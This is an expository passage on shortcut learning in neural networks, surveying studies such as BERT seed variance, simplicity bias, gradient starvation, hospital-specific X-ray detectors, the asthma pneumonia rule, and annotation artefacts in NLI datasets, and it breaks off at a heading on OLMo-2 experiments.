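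The seed mattered much more in an experiment with language. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, started from one copy of BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. They trained it further 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the order of the examples and the starting numbers of a small final stage. All 100 versions scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs of sentences with subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Scores on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

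The runs that scored near zero had evidently learned to answer "yes" whenever the two sentences shared their words. The best runs had learned something more, but they scored only 66 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The experiment shows that chance can determine how far a model relies on a shortcut, but not that any run fully learned the sound rule.

Later work suggests that the runs differed in kind as well as in degree. Training can be pictured as a walk downhill through a landscape where each location is a setting of the network's numbers and the height is its error. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the models relying on shared words lay in a separate valley from the models that did better. Further training would therefore be unlikely to move a model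 from the first valley to the second. Both valleys are about equally deep on the training data, so the slope does not lead a model out of either.

### Simplicity bias

Networks err in the same direction too often for chance to explain it. Many researchers think the usual training procedure favours simple rules, a tendency called *simplicity bias*, and that this is one reason networks with millions of adjustable numbers do not just memorise their data. The same bias can also favour shortcuts, which are often simple. A rule that separates swans from bears by colour needs a single threshold and is wrong only about polar bears, while a rule based on shape is far more complicated.

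That example comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), which measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the two classes. A feature is simpler if it needs fewer pieces to reach its best possible accuracy. In the main experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four well-known image networks trained on these pictures all reached 100 per cent accuracy.

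Each test picture had a digit half and a photograph half, and shuffling one half at a time among the pictures showed which one the networks used. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling the photographs did not change their answers and barely changed their confidence. Yet the photographs contained useful information, since one of the four networks scored 95.4 per cent when trained on them alone.

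The digits were the slightly more accurate guide, so the networks might simply have chosen the better feature. Shah and colleagues ruled that out with artificial data in which the simple feature was less accurate. A single threshold on one column of numbers gave the right answer 95 per cent of the time. In each of the other columns, the two classes alternated across seven bands, so separating them took more thresholds but could be done perfectly. Small networks trained without the simple column learned the bands and scored 100 per cent. When the simple column was included in training, they scored about 95 per cent on the test, and shuffling that column's values reduced their accuracy to chance.

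A better rule was available and the training data favoured it, so this is neither structural failure nor underspecification. The networks' scores of between 98 and almost 100 per cent on their training examples suggest that they learned the simple column, then memorised most of the examples it got wrong. That left little error that learning the bands could remove. An ordinary held-out test would have shown the lost accuracy only to someone who already knew that 100 per cent was possible. Shah and colleagues tried a wide range of training settings and none fixed the problem, though they note that this does not prove it cannot be fixed.

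It is less clear how far the result extends beyond such data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, pointed out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supplied a rigorous one, but only for networks with a single intermediate layer. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the digit-and-photograph experiment with ten classes instead of two. The network again relied mainly on the digits, but the paper found only some evidence for the extreme form of the bias, in which a network keeps no information about the more complex features.

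The bias also depends on how networks are trained. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks in successive rounds, pushing later rounds towards information that earlier ones had neglected. The intermediate stages of the later networks contained much more information about the photographs, even though the digits were still there. The ordinary procedure had therefore left out information that the networks could learn. But when Yunis tried several ways of encouraging variety in language models, the resulting models did no better on unfamiliar text than a group that differed only in their random seeds.

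### Gradient starvation

A network that has learned one good feature can stop learning another because of how training measures error. Classifiers usually learn by reducing *cross-entropy*, a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Each example changes the network's parameters in proportion to 1 − p, so an example that the network already answers correctly with 99 per cent confidence changes them very little, whichever feature produced the answer.

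In the blurred version of the star-and-moon example, the network starts by giving every picture a probability of 50 per cent, so each exerts a force of 0.5. Shape points the right way in 85 per cent of pictures and the wrong way in 15 per cent, so the average push towards using shape is 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.35. If the network learns position first, up to its proper weight of 2.94, the 95 per cent of pictures in which position is right exert a force of only 0.05 each, while the other 5 per cent exert 0.95. The average force is then 0.095. This reduces the push towards shape to 0.095 × 0.7, or about 0.07, so the network still learns shape, but at about a fifth of the speed.

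If position matched the answer in every picture, eventually no picture would push the network strongly to change. As the network's confidence kept rising, the push towards using shape would shrink towards zero. This effect is called *gradient starvation*, because the "gradient" is the set of pushes that training applies.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) introduced the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, with an experiment much like the one in the tank story. They brightened every photograph of a dog, darkened every photograph of a cat and trained a standard network to tell the two apart. It classified 100 per cent of the altered test photographs correctly, but only 43.2 per cent of the originals. The altered photographs still showed whiskers and ears, but the network had learned to use brightness.

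Tachet des Combes and colleagues attributed this to frequency. Brightness distinguished every photograph, whereas any one detail of an animal appears in only some. They also proved a version of the claim under very restrictive assumptions. Suppose one feature appears in every example of a class, a second appears in a tenth of them, and neither appears in the other class. By the time the network is 99.99 per cent confident about examples with only the first feature, it is at most 72 per cent confident about an example with only the second, even though the second feature is just as conclusive.

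However, brightness is also a very simple feature, so the experiment with cats and dogs cannot show whether the model relied on it because it was frequent or because it was simple. Frequency cannot be the whole explanation, because every example in Shah and colleagues' artificial data contained every feature, and models still relied on the simplest one.

*Gradient Starvation* replaced frequency with a more general notion of strength, roughly how prominent a feature is in the network's initial response to the data. One feature starves another if strengthening the first weakens the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified model of a very wide network when two features differ in strength and their learning is linked. It also demonstrates the effect with two classes of points on a plane. At first, only a curved boundary could separate the classes,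 and a network trained on them used both the horizontal and the vertical coordinate. The experimenters then moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could just fit between them, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different architecture and several standard remedies for overfitting did not make it use the vertical coordinate.

Geirhos and colleagues note that animals can show a similar effect, which psychologists call blocking. Once animals have learned that a flash of light reliably predicts food, they sometimes fail to learn that a second signal predicts it equally well.

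On this account, learning the shortcut does less harm than failing to learn anything else. *Gradient Starvation* gives the example of a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Following the arrows would not prevent a network from also learning chess, but once the arrows have removed its error, training has nothing left to correct. The paper's proposed change to training, a penalty on very large outputs, fits this explanation. It raised the test score on Colored MNIST from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent, and the network learned the colours as thoroughly as before but also learned the digits. However, the experimenters tuned their method using the test conditions, which a designer who has not foreseen the shortcut cannot do.

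### Whether more data cures the problem

Most of these experiments used small networks or deliberately simple data. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern argues that modern practice makes a failure like the one in the tank story unlikely. Engineers routinely vary the brightness, cropping and colour of their training images at random, which makes overall brightness a poor guide. They also train on large collections with many categories and photographs from many sources. A trick that identifies only tanks doesn't help with the other categories, so training should gradually replace such tricks with features that work more widely. Even a network meant for a few hundred specialised photographs usually starts from one already trained on a large collection.

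Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcuts remain even in datasets that are orders of magnitude larger, because many shortcuts reflect how the world is arranged. Cows usually stand on grass, so a million more photographs of cows will mostly show more grass. They add that language models such as BERT still use shortcuts despite being trained on large bodies of text.

The two sides are partly talking about different things, as the example of the blurred stars and moons shows. Adding more pictures from the same source leaves the weights at 1.73 for shape and 2.94 for position. But if we add an equal number of pictures from a second source, in which position is unrelated to the answer, position matches the answer in only 72.5 per cent of the whole collection. Its weight falls to ln(0.725 / 0.275), or about 0.97, which is less than the weight for shape, so shape now decides every answer.

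This works only if the network cannot distinguish the two sources. If it can, the best rule is to use position for pictures from the first source and shape for pictures from the second.

A more capable network can also avoid the shortcut without any change in the data. If it recognises the blurred shapes correctly 97 per cent of the time, shape has a weight of 3.48 and overrides position. Scale should therefore help when it adds sources that break the unwanted link or makes the network better at recognising the intended feature. It should help much less when the link holds nearly everywhere, as with cows and grass, and the intended feature remains hard to recognise.

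The evidence on images is consistent with this. The car recogniser that did worse on another collection's cars comes from a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, before neural networks became standard for such work. Gwern stresses that accuracy did not fall to near zero in any of their comparisons, that later studies mostly found small losses, and that classifiers that did better on the original images usually also did better on new ones. Gwern also describes a 2019 comparison in which an older method identified horses by a copyright watermark, while a neural network used the right parts of the picture. The network may still have identified aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them, but unlike the watermark, which belonged to one collection of photographs, sky is often behind aeroplanes in other pictures too.

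D'Amour and colleagues tested the effect of scale more directly. Besides their 50 copies of ResNet-50, they trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first learned from 300 million images. The copies of BiT differed only in the random choices made during their final training on ImageNet. The table gives each group's average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

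| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

BiT did better on every test, and its advantage was much greater on altered and unusual images than on ordinary ones, which supports Gwern's view. But its copies still varied several times more on those images than on the ordinary test, so even training on 300 million images had not settled how the network would behave on altered or unusual ones. BiT had both a larger network and more data, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Higher accuracy on altered images also does not show which features BiT used. BiT is small by today's standards, and the pattern may have changed since 2020.

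Experiments with language models are evidence against Gwern's point about starting from a network already trained on a large collection. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models started from the same well-trained copy of BERT, and many still learned to rely on shared words. The starting model's general knowledge made a better rule possible but did not ensure that the models would learn it in later training.

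Adding variety to the training data can work very well when designers choose it to break a particular link. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* added stretched versions of the mathematical problems. Where the search programs relied on the order of the values, models that had scored an R² of at most 0.28 on stretched problems then scored at least 0.53. As the calculation with stars and moons would suggest, performance on the original problems got worse, with R² falling by as much as 0.31 in some cases. The researchers could choose the right variety only because they already knew that stretching the values was irrelevant to those programs.

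## Wrong lessons in medical images and patient records

Some of the best-measured wrong lessons come from hospital data, because hospitals record what happened to each patient and researchers can train a detector on one hospital's data and test it on another's. The data also reflects how the staff worked in many ways. An X-ray carries signs of the machine that took it, and a patient's file lists the tests that a worried doctor ordered. A program can therefore often predict an illness from how the hospital handled the patient.

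### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a standard image network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. They tested the network only on X-rays from patients who were not in the training data.

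| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on the two hospitals' combined X-rays, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when tested on each hospital's X-rays separately. The combined score was higher because 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled "pneumonia", against 1.2 per cent of the NIH's. Mount Sinai supplied 91 per cent of the pneumonia cases in the combined collection but only 20 per cent of the other X-rays. Ranking patients by hospital, without using the X-rays at all, gave an AUC of 0.861.

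Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell which hospital an X-ray came from, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 test X-rays from the NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have prevented the network from identifying the hospital, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to do so with at least 95 per cent certainty.

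To find out whether the pneumonia detectors relied on recognising the hospital, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Five per cent of the patients in every set had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
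|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as in the hospitals it had trained on. The further the rates diverged, the better it did in the training hospitals, but it did not improve in Indiana. It may have done worse there, but this is less certain because the Indiana collection had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

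In the first table, the network trained on both hospitals also had the highest AUC in Indiana, although the small number of cases makes this uncertain too. Combining the two hospitals' data may therefore have produced a better detector as well as a very misleading test score. Another hospital should not have expected the network to match its test AUC of 0.931, even if it was the best of the three.

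Training and using a detector in a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network could also distinguish Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency department X-rays, with no mistakes in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its X-rays with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent against 32.8), so the type of machine was a clue to the diagnosis.

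New equipment can also reveal differences between models that ordinary tests miss. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a detector for diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting numbers in the last stage of training. The copies' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Two copies gave about equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types but behaved quite differently on the fifth.

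### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported detectors that recognised the disease in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Researchers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so they often took all of these from one source and all the X-rays of other patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near worst-case confounding, because every consistent difference between the sources predicts the disease perfectly. In Zech and colleagues' data, the hospital was a strong but imperfect predictor of disease.

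DeGrave and colleagues built their own detectors using published methods. Their positive cases were 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and their negative cases were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. They also built a second collection that they expected to be safer, with 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital in Valencia, Spain, and 1,596 positive ones from several hospitals in the same region.

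Detectors trained on either collection had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from that collection. DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs of only 0.76 and 0.70 when they tested the detectors on the other collection. Guessing gives 0.5, so the detectors lost roughly half or more of their advantage over chance. The Spanish collection was no safer than the other, perhaps because its positive and negative X-rays came from different periods and partly from different hospitals.

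Harder cases in the second collection do not fully explain the gap, which remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted as positive only the X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The second collection might have been harder because its Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive without any visible sign of disease in the lungs, while scientific papers tend to print clear cases. Simpler networks did no better.

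Heatmaps suggested that the detectors were using the markers for left and right, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by editing X-rays. When they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image, the detector's estimate for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50 per cent. The estimate for the positive image fell only to about 99 per cent, so the detector was also using something else in that image. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

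Even the lower scores on the second collection probably overstate how well the detectors recognize the disease. In both collections, patients' positions differed in similar ways between positive and negative X-rays, so a detector could use position as a shortcut on either. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that signs of the disease account for only a minority of the detectors' performance, and that a good result at a new hospital does not prove a detector is sound.

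This probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that clinical use of such detectors was probably "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had installed one detector, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers' main recommendation is that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. They audited hundreds of variations on a typical detector and found that better data helped much more than a different network design.

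Who assembles the data also seems to matter. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) checked four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative X-rays. COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, had both differences, while the other three, curated by medical professionals, had neither. However, one of those three came from the project that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish positives. A model can still learn shortcuts from a collection that passes a check for these two, especially once somebody combines it with X-rays from elsewhere.

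COVID-19 was an extreme case because the disease was new, but a similar problem arises with images of other diseases. Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, told Communications of the ACM that images of tuberculosis often come from poorer countries with older machines. These machines leave a digital signature that a network can learn to associate with the disease.

### Reading race from X-rays

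Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks can identify a patient's race from X-rays, although doctors cannot. They tested some likely explanations, such as differences in build between groups. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and breast density with an AUC of 0.54, so neither could explain the result.

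A network might combine many weak clues, but if each had an AUC of 0.55, and they were independent and normally distributed, it would need about a hundred to reach an AUC of 0.90.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) offers a partial explanation for a different kind of image, ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks trained on these videos predicted age and sex well, including at another institution, as expected from the known effects of both on the heart. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions did not transfer well. The paper's experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other attributes that differed between racial groups in the patient population. Those differences can vary between hospitals, which would explain the poor transfer.

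This does not settle how networks recognise race in X-rays, which they do much more accurately, or whether disease detectors use race. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) examines what such detectors encode about a patient besides the disease. If a disease has different rates in two groups in the training data, recognising the group improves the held-out score, just as recognising the hospital did in Zech and colleagues' experiment. A detector that relies on the group will then give wrong answers wherever the rates differ from those in the training data, and a doctor who cannot see race in the X-ray will have no reason to suspect it.

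### How asthma came to look protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes the best-known wrong lesson from patient records. A project in the 1990s aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the project's programs learned rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

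Doctors knew that pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, so they admitted these patients promptly, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. From their records, the program learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death.

Suppose, with invented figures, that pneumonia kills 20 per cent of patients with asthma who stay at home and 5 per cent of those in intensive care, and that 10 per cent of other patients die. If doctors send every patient with asthma to intensive care, the records will show a death rate of 5 per cent with asthma and 10 per cent without. The program has learned

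P(death | asthma, the care that doctors chose) = 5 per cent

but someone deciding whether to send the patient home needs

P(death | asthma, treatment at home) = 20 per cent

The first figure is correct and would help predict how many beds will be free next week. But a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would send patients with asthma home because they seemed to be at low risk, withholding the treatment that had made their risk low. Of every 1,000 such patients, 200 would die instead of 50.

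No held-out test could have revealed this, because the held-out patients had received the same care. Testing the rule at another hospital would probably not have helped either, since doctors there would also have given patients with asthma special care. The pneumonia detectors did worse at a new hospital, but the asthma rule could have passed every test on existing records and failed only when somebody acted on it. Gwern argues that a system's mistakes tend to supply the examples that correct them. That would apply here too, but many of those examples would be patients who died.

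The hospitals never used the rule. The project's neural network was more accurate than its simpler models, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. It had learned from the same records and might have learned the same thing about asthma in a form they could not read. They could have corrected for asthma, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed.

### Predicting illness or repeating suspicion

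Doctors' decisions also affect predictions in systems that hospitals already use. Epic, whose record-keeping software is common in American hospitals, supplies a model that repeatedly estimates each hospitalized patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It distinguished patients with sepsis from the others much less well than Epic had reported. It missed most of the patients who developed sepsis and raised many false alarms.

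Such a model is useful only if it warns doctors of something they don't already suspect. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests and antibiotics, which go into the record. If the model's estimate then rises, an evaluation covering the whole hospital stay will count this as a success, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues examined this problem at the same hospital in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). When they excluded estimates made after doctors had begun to test for or treat sepsis, the model did no better than guessing.

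This is what one would expect if the model mostly repeated doctors' suspicions, but it does not prove that the model did so. Early sepsis may be hard to detect, so a model that used only signs of illness might also have failed. A better test would change the record of what the doctors did while leaving the patient's condition the same.

D'Amour and colleagues did something similar with a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The model was trained on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. Most patients have this measured in the morning as part of a broad set of tests. When doctors are worried about a patient, they often order extra samples at other times of day, usually with a smaller set of tests. The time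 and choice of tests therefore reveal the doctors' concern, whatever the results.

The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, which did almost equally well on a held-out test. They then shifted the test patients' records to a different time of day and removed the blood tests that were not directly relevant to kidney injury. The creatinine results stayed the same, but the predictions got worse, much more so in some versions than in others. Two versions that differed only in random seed each changed many decisions, mostly about different patients or at different times.

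The models therefore relied partly on the hospital's routine. D'Amour and colleagues note that the separation between routine and health is not perfect, because kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests also contained information about the patient's health. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the time of day did just as well on the held-out test. That shortcut was not necessary for the model's score, so in this respect the problem was underspecification. The asthma rule is different, because a model that rated asthma as dangerous would have predicted the recorded deaths less accurately.

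### When a doctor's concern is legitimate evidence

A doctor's judgement can sometimes be reasonable evidence to use. Skin doctors sometimes draw purple marks around a suspicious lesion. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes a study by Winkler and colleagues (2019), who tested a commercial skin-cancer detector on photographs of lesions with and without such marks and found that the marks made it more likely to call a lesion malignant. Journalists reported that another skin-cancer classifier was more likely to diagnose cancer when a photograph included a ruler, because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them.

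Gwern is not convinced that either system learned anything wrong. The purple mark is informative because it shows that a doctor was concerned, and the training photographs included marks because real-world photographs do. He also doubts that doctors will stop measuring worrying lesions. He would test the detector in several hospitals and follow every patient until it was clear who had cancer. If the detector did much worse than in its original tests, something would have gone wrong, possibly because of the marks.

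D'Amour and colleagues take the opposite view of the same marks. They agree that a mark can be informative, since the doctor may have known things the photograph does not show, and even that the best-scoring predictor would have to use it. But a detector used in diagnosis may receive the photograph before any doctor has marked the lesion. It would then treat the absence of a mark as evidence that the lesion is harmless, when it only means that nobody has examined the patient yet.

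Zech and colleagues give a similar example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many X-rays of collapsed lungs in the NIH collection show the tube. A network can learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. It might do well in every hospital that treats collapsed lungs this way but still miss the condition in an emergency department, where new patients don't have a tube yet.

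Even when the mark is present, a detector that relies on it may mislead the doctor who made it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one lesion in ten is malignant, and that a doctor's examination multiplies the odds of cancer by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1, or 50 per cent. The doctor marks the lesion, and a detector that has learned only to recognise marks classifies it as suspicious. If the doctor treats this as an independent opinion of equal value, the odds rise to 9:1, or 90 per cent. But the detector's output adds no information about the lesion, so the correct figure is still 50 per cent.

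A model can also learn a wrong lesson from a real association. DeGrave told the Allen School that a COVID-19 detector might infer from an X-ray that a patient is old and raise its estimate because the disease is more common in older people. A doctor who expects the detector to judge only the lungs will already have taken the patient's age into account, so age would be counted twice.

Gwern is right that a change in output when someone adds ink does not prove the detector is worse at finding cancer. His field trial would be a good test if the hospitals used the detector exactly as they planned to use it later. But if doctors marked the lesions first, a detector that only recognised ink could do well in the trial yet be useless to them. The trial would also have to compare doctors with and without the detector. A mark showing a doctor's concern is a legitimate proxy if it will be present when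 the program makes its prediction and the person using the prediction does not already know what the mark means. A program that sorts old photographs for a cancer registry could reasonably use the ink, but one that tells patients whether to see a doctor could not.

### Audits of 2025 and 2026

Recent work suggests the problem is still common. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no COVID-19 imaging models fit for clinical use, and warns that adding data does not necessarily help.

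In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a conference in April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues trained two standard networks on a well-known collection of skin photographs. Coloured bandages appear in 50 per cent of the benign cases but only 0.5 per cent of the malignant ones. The networks' accuracy averaged 74 and 72 per cent across four groups (benign and malignant lesions, each with and without bandages), but was only 39 and 34 per cent on malignant lesions with a bandage. A bandage is hard to defend as a sign of a doctor's judgement about cancer, yet it led the networks to miss most of the cancers that had one.

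Ahsan and colleagues also mention a detector of broken bones in CT scans that relied on safety blankets. The hospital gave these to inpatients, so a blanket showed that somebody had already decided to admit the patient.

Speech recordings have similar problems. Researchers hope to detect conditions such as depression and Parkinson's disease from a person's voice. But Liu and colleagues found that a program could detect Alzheimer's disease in one widely used collection with nearly 100 per cent accuracy from the silent parts of the recordings alone. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the same problem in five other collections. They trained some classifiers on full recordings and others on only the parts where software detected no speech, and no speaker appeared in both the training and the test data. The table shows *F1 scores* for four of the collections, using sound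 features from a standard speech network. An F1 score combines the rates of missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Collection and condition | Speakers | Full recording | Parts without speech | Parts without speech, after noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria (impaired control of speech) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ, depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
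| Neurovoz, Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Everyone in the fifth collection stutters, so Jouaiti and Ma had the classifier predict where each recording was made instead. It scored 0.85 using the full recordings and 0.89 using only the parts without speech. If somebody combined recordings from two places with different proportions of patients, a classifier could use the place to predict the illness, as with the pneumonia X-rays.

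The evidence is strongest for TORGO, where the classifier did at least as well without speech, although the dataset has only 15 speakers. MDVR-KCL shows no such effect in this comparison, because the score fell sharply without speech. The depression result is harder to interpret because only 66 of the 275 participants were depressed, so a program that called everyone healthy would have an F1 score of about 0.66 on the whole collection. With another set of sound features, the classifier scored 0.66 on full recordings and 0.67 without speech, so it may have learned nothing useful from either.

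The parts without speech may also contain real signs of illness, since dysarthria affects breathing and the software removes only speech. Jouaiti and Ma found that the most important features in TORGO were related to loudness. People with dysarthria often speak too loudly or too softly, but loudness also depends on how far away the microphone is. When the researchers adjusted the recordings to the same loudness, the classifier still scored 0.83, relying mainly on features of the voice itself. So at least some of the information in TORGO seems to come from the speakers, though a classifier trained on the original recordings may get much of its score from the microphone.

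## Language models that answer from the form of a sentence

Some speech classifiers can detect Alzheimer's disease from the silent parts of a recording. Similarly, language models built before 2020 could often correctly predict whether one sentence followed from another when given only one of the two.

In natural language inference, a model reads a *premise*, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a second sentence, the *hypothesis*, and labels the hypothesis as definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). To build a large collection called SNLI, researchers paid online workers to write one hypothesis of each kind for each premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67 per cent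 of SNLI correctly and about 53 per cent of MultiNLI, a later and more varied collection. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35 per cent.

The workers' wording revealed the labels. To contradict a premise, they often wrote "nobody" or "never", or described someone sleeping, which rules out most other activities. Even "cat" suggested a contradiction, because so many premises described photographs of dogs. For entailment, workers tended to write short sentences with general words, such as "animal" for "dog". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example of entailment for the two dogs was "There are animals outdoors". Neutral sentences were longer, because workers often added a purpose.

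Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns *annotation artefacts*. They may occur even when every example is correctly labelled, because they come from how often certain words appear with each label. Deleting the easy examples can therefore create new artefacts. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would leave the word only in the other two classes and make it a clue to those.

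To test how much full models relied on the artefacts, Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples into those their one-sentence classifier got right and those it got wrong. In SNLI, the best of three leading models scored 93.4 per cent on the first group and 72.7 per cent on the second. The models evidently benefited from the artefacts, but they must also have used the premise, since a model using only the classifier's clues would have got the whole second group wrong.

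Collections written by language models have the same problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers did well on them after seeing only one sentence of each pair. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models may share patterns of wording. SNLI is still in use, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the dataset's strongest clues to contradiction.

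### Grammar as a clue to the subject

Most of these clues are individual words, which researchers can find by counting and now often find automatically. Grammar can also be a clue. A *syntactic template* is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in a body of text. For example, "Where is Paris located?" follows the template adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A *domain* is a subject area, such as geography or cookery. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) examined whether language models learn to associate templates with domains, and whether this association can override a question's meaning.

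They count a template τ as spuriously predictive of a domain d if it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

P(τ | d) ≫ P(τ)

By Bayes' rule, such a template also makes the domain more likely, so a model can use grammar to guess what a question is about. This does no harm as long as the guess is right. To find out what happens when grammar and meaning come apart, Shaib and colleagues compared five kinds of prompt:

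| Prompt | Example | Template | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Original | Original |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Same | Same |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Same | Reversed or broken |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Same | None |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Different | Same |

A model that relies on meaning should answer "France" to the exact, synonym and paraphrase prompts but not to the other two. But one model that Shaib and colleagues tested also answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?".

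### Training OLMo-2 on one template per relation

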